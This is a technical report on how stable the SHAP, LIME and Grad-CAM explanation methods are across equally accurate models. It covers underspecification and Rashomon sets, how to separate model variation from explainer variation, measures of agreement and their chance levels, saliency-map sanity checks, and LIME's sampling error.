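# Comparing SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM: how stable are their explanations when many models fit the data equally well?

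## Underspecified models and post-hoc explanations

A machine-learning model uses numerical parameters, fitted to past examples, to turn an input such as a loan application or a photograph into a prediction. Large models have so many parameters that nobody can tell from them why the model made a particular prediction. Explanation methods score how much each input feature, or each region of an image, contributed to the prediction. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are among the best known, and many researchers interpret the attention maps of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, in the same way.

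SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM each explain one trained model, but training on the same data could usually have produced many equally accurate models that rely on different features. Suppose a bank retrains its credit model and the accuracy stays the same, but rejected applicants now receive different reasons. The new model may work differently from the old one, or the explanation method may be unstable and would have given different reasons even without the retraining. A comparison of explanation methods is of little use unless it can distinguish between these two causes.

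### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same error on held-out data of the kind it trained on. A pipeline here is a model design together with its data and training procedure. They compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has infinitely many solutions and nothing to favour any of them. Which predictor the pipeline returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number used to generate the initial parameters.

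In one experiment, the group trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed between runs. The fifty networks performed almost identically on ordinary test images, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7%, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on clean images. A network's accuracy on clean images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

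The spread in the networks' accuracy matters more here than the fall. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which a model learns to rely on a misleading feature because it predicts the labels in the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that predicts those data as well as possible has to use the ink, so a good explanation method should highlight the ink for every accurate model. Under underspecification, there is no single set of features that every accurate model has to use. The ResNet experiment shows that networks with the same test score can process images differently, but it measured accuracy, not explanations, so it doesn't show which features the fifty networks used.

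### The Rashomon set

Statisticians had met the problem much earlier. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. In his simplest example, a regression may use five of thirty available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations, which together use fourteen variables. Only x8 appears in more than one, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on three-dimensional data from different starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

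Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many models fit the data equally well, someone who fits a model to learn how the data arose could not determine which model generated them.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into an exact object. Take a class F of models, a loss L that measures error on a data point Z, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is

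R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε },

in words, every model in the class whose expected loss exceeds that of the reference by no more than ε. The reference is often the best model in the class. Fisher and colleagues then measure how much each member relies on a given variable: they scramble the variable, so that it carries no information about the outcome, and divide the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The lowest and highest ratios in the set form a range that they call model class reliance. Where the range is wide, the importance of the variable is largely a fact about the model somebody happened to pick.

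Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can we Agree?* that computing the whole set is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In practice, researchers train a number of models and keep those that pass the threshold. Which models pass depends on the data used to check them. Fisher and colleagues estimate the loss on the sample at hand, whereas *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses a test set that the models have not seen, which keeps out models that have merely memorised their training examples.

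How varied a Rashomon set is also depends on the candidate models. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models from six families to predict Californian house prices and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. All 16 that remained were variants of gradient-boosted decision trees. A published "Rashomon set" can therefore be much less varied than the term suggests. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, deliberately use a narrower "underspecification set", whose models share the same design and training options but differ in random seed. Unlike a Rashomon set, it cannot contain both a neural network and a decision forest.

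### Post-hoc attributions

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, computed after training without changing the model. This report compares attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature or image region contributed to the prediction.

LIME alters one input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to those results. The simple model's weights serve as the feature scores. SHAP takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features, according to how much the prediction changes as each feature becomes known. Grad-CAM uses the activations and gradients inside a convolutional network to highlight the regions of an image that most support a chosen class. An attention map shows the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different words or image patches.

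Poiret and colleagues sort such methods by what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only the outputs for inputs of its own choosing; LIME belongs here, and so does Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP. A model-specific method reads activations, gradients or weights, as Grad-CAM and attention maps do. (SHAP falls on both sides of the line, since variants such as DeepSHAP make use of a network's internals.)

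An auditor who can query a lender's model but cannot open it has to use a model-agnostic method, which will work on a forest, a regression or a neural network. Such a method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so if two models return the same output for every possible input, it must give them the same scores, apart from its own sampling noise. Grad-CAM can give two such networks different heatmaps, because their layers may arrange the computation differently. A change in a Grad-CAM map after retraining is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the model's behaviour than a change in well-converged SHAP values is.

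### Three kinds of difference

Two attributions for the same input can differ for three reasons, and each has its own name here.

Explainer variation is the difference between explanations when the same method is run again on the same model and input. LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so their scores can change from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example from German credit data, in which a neural network confidently classed an applicant as a bad risk. Two runs of SHAP on the same network and applicant had none of their top three features in common. The top three were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the other.

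Model variation is the difference between explanations when the method and input stay fixed but the model is retrained or replaced. To isolate it, researchers have to remove explainer variation. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks per dataset, changing only the seed for the initial weights, and checked that their DeepSHAP values had converged before comparing them. Without such a precaution, a difference between the explanations of two retrained models mixes both kinds of variation in unknown proportions. Ley and colleagues also cite a finding by Brunet and colleagues that disagreement between the predictions of equally good models is a poor indicator of disagreement between their explanations.

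Method disagreement occurs when explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP give different explanations for the same model and input. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) documents it for six explanation methods and eight predictive models on four datasets. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered it in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it.

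The literature uses these names inconsistently. Ley and colleagues use "explanatory multiplicity" to mean model variation. Hwang and colleagues use "explanation multiplicity" for differences between reruns of an entire pipeline, which can come from the model, the explainer or both. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires checking what was held fixed in each.

### Stability and faithfulness

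Explanations can stay the same (stability) without correctly describing what the model computes (faithfulness). For example, a method that returned "age" as the decisive feature for every model and every applicant would be perfectly stable but carry no information about any model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) split faithfulness into two conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The scores should predict how the output changes when someone intervenes on the features, and the interventions should produce the kind of inputs that the model was trained to handle. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which builds models with interpretability constraints from the start and so has an interest in finding fault with post-hoc methods, but the conditions are still useful. A small example shows how a method can meet one condition without the other, and why a faithful method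 cannot be stable across all equally good models.

Suppose a dataset has two features, x1 and x2, that are equal in every training example, perhaps because two departments recorded the same measurement. The outcome is twice their common value. Then any weighted sum of x1 and x2 whose weights add up to 2 predicts the outcome perfectly, including 2·x1, x1 + x2, 2·x2 and 3·x1 − x2. Testing on data where the two features are equal cannot distinguish these models.

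The starting weights determine which model training produces. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Since x1 and x2 are equal in every example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same throughout training. Training ends at x1 + x2 if the weights start equal, and at 2·x1 if the weight of x1 starts out larger by 2.

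Suppose the input is (1, 1) and both features have a mean of 0. SHAP evaluates the model with some features treated as absent and fills in their values from a sample called the background data. If it fills in each feature independently of the other, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times (its value minus its mean).

| Model | Prediction at (1, 1) | SHAP values at (1, 1) | Prediction at (3, 1) |
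|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | 2 | (2, 0) | 6 |
| x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| 2·x2 | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 3·x1 − x2 | 2 | (3, −1) | 8 |

The four explanations disagree, even on the sign of x2's score, but each is correct for its model. The model 2·x1, for example, ignores x2. A method that gave 2·x1 and 2·x2 the same scores would misdescribe at least one of them. Variation in explanations across models is therefore not by itself evidence against an explanation method, because a faithful method must give different scores where the models compute different things.

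One objection to these scores is that SHAP arrives at (2, 0) by evaluating the model at points such as (1, 0), where the features differ, although the data contain no such points. An alternative is to fill in an absent feature with values that are plausible given the features still present. If x2 = 1 is known, x1 is filled in as 1, so either feature alone gives the full prediction of 2. The credit then splits evenly, and every model in the table gets (1, 1). These scores are stable and rely only on realistic inputs, but they hide the fact that 2·x1 does not use x2, and they wrongly imply that changing x2 alone would change its output. Hwang and colleagues describe the treatment of absent features as a modelling decision. The even split is a sensible way to show what information in the data bears on the outcome, but it is the wrong answer to the question of what this model computes.

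That question becomes urgent when the features differ, as in the last column of the table, where the predictions at (3, 1) range from 2 to 8. Scores that predict a trait from a person's genes are a real example. They use many variants that are nearly duplicates of one another, and accuracy depends little on which variant represents its cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such predictors of eye pressure, choosing the representatives at random. The predictors had similar errors on held-out British data. Their errors varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and were only weakly related to their errors on the British data (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement). *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes something similar for policies, which are programs that choose one action after another. Policies with provably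 identical behaviour had different attributions, and their behaviour diverged once conditions changed. In such cases, differing attributions are a sign that the models may behave differently under new conditions, which the accuracy figures do not show.

Some differences between models' explanations may not be real. Spieker and colleagues tested this by shifting single features and measuring how far each prediction moved, using 27 models with nearly equal accuracy on red wine data. With SHAP, 12% of the comparisons between two models disagreed about the top feature. In 66% of those disagreements, the models failed the check that each should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. With LIME, practically all 27 models had the same top feature on every test input. Spieker and colleagues suspect that much of SHAP's variation comes from the explainer. However, the check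 is somewhat unfair as a test of SHAP, because a SHAP value depends on a feature's distance from its average as well as the model's sensitivity to it. For example, if x1 averages zero, the model 2·x1 is as sensitive to x1 at x1 = 0 as anywhere else, but the SHAP value of x1 there is zero.

LIME's uniformity is just as hard to interpret, because either one feature dominates in all 27 models or LIME hides real differences between them. Spieker and colleagues don't determine which. Their test of faithfulness within single models gives no reason to assume that LIME hides differences, because its scores tracked the measured sensitivities slightly better than SHAP's did, with rank correlations of 0.31 against 0.29 on the wine data and 0.71 against 0.63 on house prices.

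## Setting up the comparison: models, test cases and measures of agreement

The red wine experiment did not show whether SHAP's top features changed because the models differed or because SHAP drew new random samples. An experimenter can find out by running each explanation method several times on each of many models. The choice of models and inputs comes first, because how reliable the answer is depends on it.

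### Choosing the models

How much worse than the best model may another model be and still count as equally good? Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, kept every network whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. They had trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles. Nearly all of them passed, except on a set of radar signals called Ionosphere, where 51 of 100 did. A tolerance this wide can admit quite unequal models: if the best classifier is right 95% of the time, one that is right 90% of the time makes twice as many errors. (In practice the accuracies in each set varied by only about one point.)

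A very narrow tolerance selects models by luck. Suppose two models are equally accurate in the long run, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of 1,000 test records. The difference between their measured accuracies then has a standard error of √(0.10/1000), or one percentage point. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) repeat their analysis at ten tolerances, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, to check whether a finding depends on the threshold. On their smallest dataset, which has 1,000 test records, the strictest tolerance allows a model only one more error than the best model.

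What to vary between training runs depends on the question. A bank that wants to know whether its explanations would stay the same after a routine retraining on the same records should vary the random seed. If it retrains every year on new customers, it should vary the training sample as well. A researcher who wants to learn about the data regardless of the kind of model used has to vary the architecture or the model class. Everything else should stay fixed. Müller and colleagues changed only the initial weights and trained every network on the same data in the same order. Apicella and colleagues changed the initial weights, the order of the training data and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) one at a time, with 100 networks for each, and then all three together.

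When models are trained on different samples, some of the inputs chosen for explanation may be in one model's training data but not in another's. SHAP's background data may also differ between models if the software draws them from the training set. Both differences can go unnoticed, but the experimenter can prevent them by setting aside the inputs and the background sample before any training begins.

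Two equally accurate models may be identical. If the training procedure ignores the random seed, a hundred runs produce a hundred copies of the same model, and every explanation method looks perfectly stable. Apicella and colleagues measure how much their models differ by ambiguity, the share of held-out inputs for which at least two models in the set predict different classes. Ambiguity never falls as models join the set, so it is only fair to compare it between sets of the same size. The average disagreement between pairs of models can be compared across sets of different sizes.

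Models that predict the same classes may still assign them different probabilities. Müller and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely different ones. The average distances were between 0.002 and 0.03. This is a good starting point for comparing explanations because the networks are distinct, but large differences between their explanations cannot come from large differences between their outputs on those inputs.

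### Choosing the inputs and repeating the explanations

An attribution explains the model's score for one class. If one network classifies an animal as a wolf and another as a husky, their heatmaps explain different classes and need not match. Müller et al. and Apicella et al. therefore compare two models only on inputs that both assign to the same class.

This filter removes the inputs on which the models differ most, so the results describe the easier cases. To study disputed cases, such as an applicant whom one model rejects and another accepts, one can instead explain the same class, say "bad risk", for every model. The filter also drops different inputs for different pairs of models. Keeping only the inputs on which all the models agree avoids this but discards more inputs.

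The explanation method then has to run several times on each model and input. Müller and colleagues computed ten explanations per input with each method that relies on random sampling, and repeated this with different numbers of samples. On dry bean data, the average distance between two Kernel SHAP runs on the same network fell from 0.61 with 25 samples to 0.16 with 125. They counted a network as converged once the next larger number of samples no longer halved the distance. Of the 99 networks, 73 had converged at 50 samples and the rest at 75, so a number of samples that is enough for one model may be too low for another.

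However, the rule is lenient. Random error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so going from 75 samples to 100 should reduce it by about 13%, well short of half. A method can "converge" by this rule and still have considerable explainer variation, so the experimenter has to measure that variation.

### Separating the sources of variation

Running a method with the same list of explainer seeds on every model gives a crossed design, a grid with one row per model and one column per seed. Take the score φ that the method gives to one feature of one input. Its variance over the whole grid splits into two parts:

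Var(φ) = variance of the model means + average variance within a model.

A model's mean is its average score over all explainer runs. The variance of these means measures model variation, and the average variance within a model measures explainer variation. This split follows the law of total variance, which *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) describes as a fundamental tool for separating sources of randomness.

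The table shows the scores that two invented methods, P and Q, give to the same feature in three models.

| Method | Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| P | B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P | C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Q | A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Q | B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Q | C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

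An experimenter who runs each method only once per model gets only the run 1 column, where P and Q have the same scores. Their total variance over the grid is also the same, but P's scores vary only between models, while Q's vary only between runs on the same model. Using more samples per explanation would make Q more stable but would not affect P.

In real data, a mean over a few runs still contains some of the explainer's noise. With R independent runs per model, the variance of the observed means is on average the true model variance plus 1/R of the explainer variance. With ten runs, a tenth of the explainer variance remains in the estimate of model variance, and the experimenter can subtract it. With a single run, all of it remains, and the experimenter cannot estimate how much to subtract. A method that relies on random sampling therefore needs at least two runs per model, while a deterministic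 method needs only one.

Using the same explainer seed for every model removes only part of the noise. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) divides the variance from two random sources into the part due to each source alone and the part due to their interaction. Suppose SHAP draws a background sample with many elderly customers. If that raises the score of income by the same amount in every model, sharing the sample between models cancels the effect when they are compared. If it raises the score only in models that combine income with age, the models will appear to differ by an amount that depends on the background sample.

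The split also works for whole explanations if one adds up the variances of all the features. The mean squared Euclidean distance between independent runs on two different models is twice the total variance, and between two runs on the same model it is twice the explainer variance. Half the difference between these two figures is the model variance. Rank-based measures do not add up in this way, so the experimenter can instead compare agreement between runs on the same model with agreement between runs on different models. If the two are about the same, the explainer's noise is enough to account for the disagreement.

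The number of models limits how precise these measures can be. If the model means are normally distributed, the standard error of their estimated variance is about 47% of the variance with 10 models and about 14% with 100. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, but the pairs share models and so provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling models, not pairs. Apicella and colleagues resampled their pools to see how precisely they could estimate the share of models within the tolerance. The typical standard deviation of that share was 0.097 with 10 models and 0.032 with 100.

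Intervals also matter for the variance shares, which can change with the measure used. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies a variance split to a different kind of interpretability work, in which automatically written descriptions of what happens inside language models are scored. For the small model Pythia-160M, the choice of text corpus accounted for 60% of the variance in one score (95% interval 47% to 72%) but only 24% in another.

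### Measures of agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations disagree. Of these, 84% counted a difference in the top features, 76% a difference in the sign of a contribution, and 72% a difference in the order of the top features. A smaller share (64%) counted a difference in how the explanations ranked certain features of interest, such as salary relative to credit score. Nearly all (96%) said that scores from different methods are not comparable, since LIME and SHAP scores measure different things.

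That last objection applies to method disagreement. When the same method explains two models with the same kind of output, the scores are in the same units, and the distance between them is meaningful. Measures based on ranks are still necessary, because a list of top features is what most people read. Two invented explanations show how far the two kinds of measure can diverge:

A = (0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.02)

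B = (0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.02)

| Measure | How to compute it | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | Features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 0 for k = 1, 0.67 for k = 3 |
| Sign agreement | As top-k overlap, but a shared feature counts only if its sign is the same in both | 0.67 for k = 3 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n the number of features | 0 |
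| Kendall's correlation | Pairs of features in the same order minus pairs in opposite order, divided by all pairs | −0.2 |
| Rank-biased overlap | Weighted average of the top-k overlap at every k, with most weight on small k | 0.60 |
| Euclidean distance | Square root of the sum of squared differences between scores | 0.045 |
| Cosine similarity | Sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths | 0.993 |

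The two explanations are almost identical by cosine similarity, but their rankings are unrelated by Spearman's correlation. They have different top features and share only two of their top three. The measures disagree because no score changed by more than 0.03, but the first four scores were so close together that these small changes reversed their order.

Which result matters depends on how the explanation is used. An applicant told only the main reason for a rejection would get a different reason from each explanation. An analyst who sees all five numbers would conclude from either explanation that four features matter about equally and the fifth hardly at all. If the explainer's own noise is around 0.02, neither explanation establishes an order among the first four. Reporting a measure of each kind is therefore sensible, as *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) does with cosine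 similarity and Spearman's correlation when it reruns an explainer on the same input.

Rank-biased overlap also depends on a parameter p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list. The version in the table is (1 − p)·Σpᵏ⁻¹A_k + pᵈ, where the sum runs from k = 1 to d, A_k is the top-k overlap, and d is now the number of features. The table uses p = 1 − 1/d, here 0.8, the setting that Hwang and colleagues chose.

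Intersection over union is another common measure for heatmaps. It requires a cut-off, such as selecting the 10% of pixels with the highest scores, and divides the number of pixels selected in both maps by the number selected in at least one. When both maps have the same number of selected pixels, a top-k overlap of o corresponds to an intersection over union of o/(2 − o), so an overlap of 0.67 becomes 0.5. Anyone comparing papers that use different measures has to convert one into the other first.

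SSIM compares the two maps patch by patch and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for patches A and B at the same position:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean score in a patch, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of possible scores. If both patches are blank, the means, variances and covariance are all zero, so only the constants remain and the result is exactly 1. Two heatmaps that are blank over most of the image can therefore have a high SSIM even if their bright spots are in different places.

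People resolve disagreements between explanations without calculating these measures. In a separate part of their study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants preferred Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and one of the gradient methods 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Neither depends on whether the explanation describes the network correctly. The preference for SHAP is therefore evidence of its reputation, not a reason to judge other methods against its output.

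### Agreement by chance

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the value that unrelated explanations would produce. If two lists each contain k of d features chosen at random, each feature in one list has probability k/d of being in the other, so the lists share k²/d features on average. With k = 3 and d = 5, the average is 1.8, so the two features that A and B share are hardly more than expected by chance.

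The same calculation affects how published results should be read. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features for COMPAS, so two random lists would share 71% of their features on average and always at least three. They report that top-k overlap was somewhat higher than most of their other measures. One of those, the share of top features in exactly the same position, has a chance level of only 14%, so some of the gap between the measures would appear even if the explanations were random. Müller and colleagues set k to about a quarter of the features in each dataset, which keeps the chance level near 25% for all of them.

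Rank-biased overlap can mislead even more. With this formula, random orderings of five features score 0.67 on average and a complete reversal still scores 0.53, so the 0.60 for A and B is below chance, even though it looks like moderate agreement. Subtracting the chance level from the observed agreement and dividing by one minus the chance level puts such measures on a common scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A and B then score 0.17 for their top three features and −0.23 for rank-biased overlap.

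Two unrelated heatmaps can have a cosine similarity close to 1 if neither contains negative values. If the standard deviation of the scores in each map is a fifth of their mean, the cosine is about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents an image classifier with a built-in importance map, reports a cosine of 0.963 between the maps produced before and after all the learned weights were replaced with random ones. The overlap of the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

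Random rankings are a weak baseline. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so two heatmaps that both highlight the middle will agree better than random ones whatever the networks compute. Hwang and colleagues judge reruns of SHAP against partly randomised rankings, which keep some of a common order. For a stricter baseline with heatmaps, the experimenter can compare one network's map for a photograph with the other network's map for a different photograph. Only agreement above that level depends on the particular image. Using two photographs from the same class, such as two of dogs, is stricter still. The same method works for tables, where one feature may rank first for nearly every applicant.

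### Bringing heatmaps to one resolution

Grad-CAM produces one score for each cell of a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, and the software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 49 scores become 50,176. Neighbouring pixels therefore have nearly the same score, so almost any similarity between two maps will be statistically significant if the test treats pixels as separate observations.

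When two networks produce Grad-CAM maps on grids of different sizes, it is better to average the finer map down to the coarser grid than to stretch both maps to the size of the image. Stretching leaves one map smoother than the other, so part of their disagreement comes from the grids. If one grid is 14 by 14 and the other is 7 by 7, each two-by-two block of cells in the finer map becomes one cell. The experimenter should then use the same grid for every pair of models, since otherwise some pairs may appear more consistent only because their grids are coarser.

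The choice of grid can determine whether two maps agree. Suppose both highlight the same block of four pixels, but one has scores of 1, 0, 0, 1 and the other 0, 1, 1, 0. Their highlights do not overlap when compared pixel by pixel, but both average 0.5 over the block, so they agree perfectly on a coarser grid. The coarser grid is suitable for testing whether both networks use a dog's head, but it would hide a difference if one relied on the eye and the other on the ear.

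Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored whole regions of each image. The correlation was only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels. They suspect that resolution explains the difference, but the pairs also differ in method. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed strongly on COMPAS, which has no pixels, so resolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

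### Maps that ignore the model

An edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture, is perfectly stable across models because it ignores the model. A method that names "age" for every applicant is stable for the same reason. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular explanation methods produce maps strikingly similar to an edge detector's, and introduced a test to detect such methods.

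"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, until every layer was random. After each step, it compared the new heatmap with the original. A variant randomised a single layer at a time and left the others intact. The paper also compared heatmaps from networks trained on the true labels with heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A method that explains what a network has learned should give clearly different maps in all these cases.

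Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. For an X-ray of a child's bones, the Guided Backpropagation maps of a trained network and of one with completely random weights were almost indistinguishable.

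For other methods, the result depends on the measure. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so the outline of a bird in the photograph stays visible after randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation of its maps stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept them. Grad-CAM's SSIM values were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues had calibrated SSIM by comparing gradient maps with random noise, which gives values near zero. That is the wrong baseline for Grad-CAM, because its smooth maps resemble each other more than they resemble noise. A shuffled baseline would have been more informative.

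More recent tests using rank correlation support the finding that Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, the correlation between Grad-CAM's original and new maps fell to 0.39 when only the classifier was randomised and to 0.18 when the whole network was. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was still 0.81 after the classifier and the last block of layers were randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised whole networks and found that, on convolutional networks, similarity stayed closest to zero for the gradient and Grad-CAM. It leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

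Binder and colleagues argue that the randomisation test is unsuitable for ranking methods. They prove that, among maps whose covariance with the original map is not negative, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it would be for random noise. A method therefore does well in the test if its maps are noisy. This would explain their finding that Guided Backpropagation does worse than the gradient in the randomisation test, but clearly better in a test that covers parts of the image and checks whether the prediction changes as the map implies.

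They also object to starting the randomisation at the top of the network. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. A faithful map must then give the lake a low score before and after the randomisation, so the two maps should be partly similar. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, randomising a single layer may barely change the output. This objection no longer applies once every layer is random, but the objection about noise still does.

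In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute the similarity between the saliency maps of trained and untrained networks to the test images. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only the digit, so both networks may highlight it and both maps may be right. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. It passed the test, as the gradient did, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

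Their experiment shows that Guided Backpropagation does depend on the weights when the model's use of the image changes drastically. Equally accurate networks trained on the same photographs will usually differ in subtler ways, and the experiment doesn't suggest that the method would detect those differences. Its failure in the randomisation checks on ordinary images is still a good reason to distrust any stability it shows there. Passing the checks proves less than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

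In a comparison of equally good models, the randomised network is most useful as a lower reference point for each method. Suppose the heatmaps of two retrained networks have a rank correlation of 0.70. If the correlation between a trained and a fully randomised network is 0.20, most of the agreement depends on what the networks learned, but if it is 0.65, nearly all of the agreement would exist without training. Decision forests have no weights to randomise, but the experimenter can retrain them on shuffled labels. This version of the control works for LIME and SHAP on any kind of model.

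## LIME: how it works and why it varies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a model near one input by a weighted sum of a few features and presents the weights as the explanation. Later experiments found that rerunning LIME on the same model can change the explanation, although *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the method, described it as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Several groups have published fixes that make reruns agree better, but equally accurate models can still get different explanations because of the inputs on which LIME queries them.

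### The algorithm

LIME first represents the input as a list of on-off switches. Each switch stands for a word in a text, or for a segment of an image, which is a connected patch of similar pixels. For tables, the software divides each numerical feature's range into bins, by default four with equal numbers of records. A feature's switch is on if its value falls in the same bin as in the original input.

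LIME then creates N altered inputs by setting the switches at random. Switching off a word deletes it, switching off a segment paints it grey, and switching off a tabular feature gives it a random value from another bin. LIME fits a regression to the model's outputs for these inputs. Querying the model can be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain one image classified by a large neural network.

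Each altered input z gets a weight that depends on its distance D from the original input x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then looks for the weighted sum g of the switches z′ that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where f is the model's output and the first term adds up the errors over all altered inputs. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty keeps most weights at zero. As that penalty is relaxed, features enter the sum one at a time. Least squares then fits the weights of the first K.

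### Sampling error

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Explaining the Explainer* that, for a linear model, LIME's scores converge as the number of perturbed samples, N, grows, with a random error proportional to 1/√N.

To estimate roughly the size of this variation, suppose each switch is on in half the samples, all samples have equal weight, and the model's output typically differs from the best weighted sum by r = 0.2. The standard error of a score is then 2r/√N. Suppose also that two features would score 0.10 and 0.08 with unlimited samples.

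| Samples (N) | Standard error of each score | Runs that rank the two features wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 36% |
| 400 | 0.020 | 24% |
| 1,600 | 0.010 | 8% |
| 6,400 | 0.005 | 0.2% |

Quadrupling the number of samples halves the error. If the scores were 0.100 and 0.099 instead, even 6,400 samples would produce the wrong order in 44% of runs.

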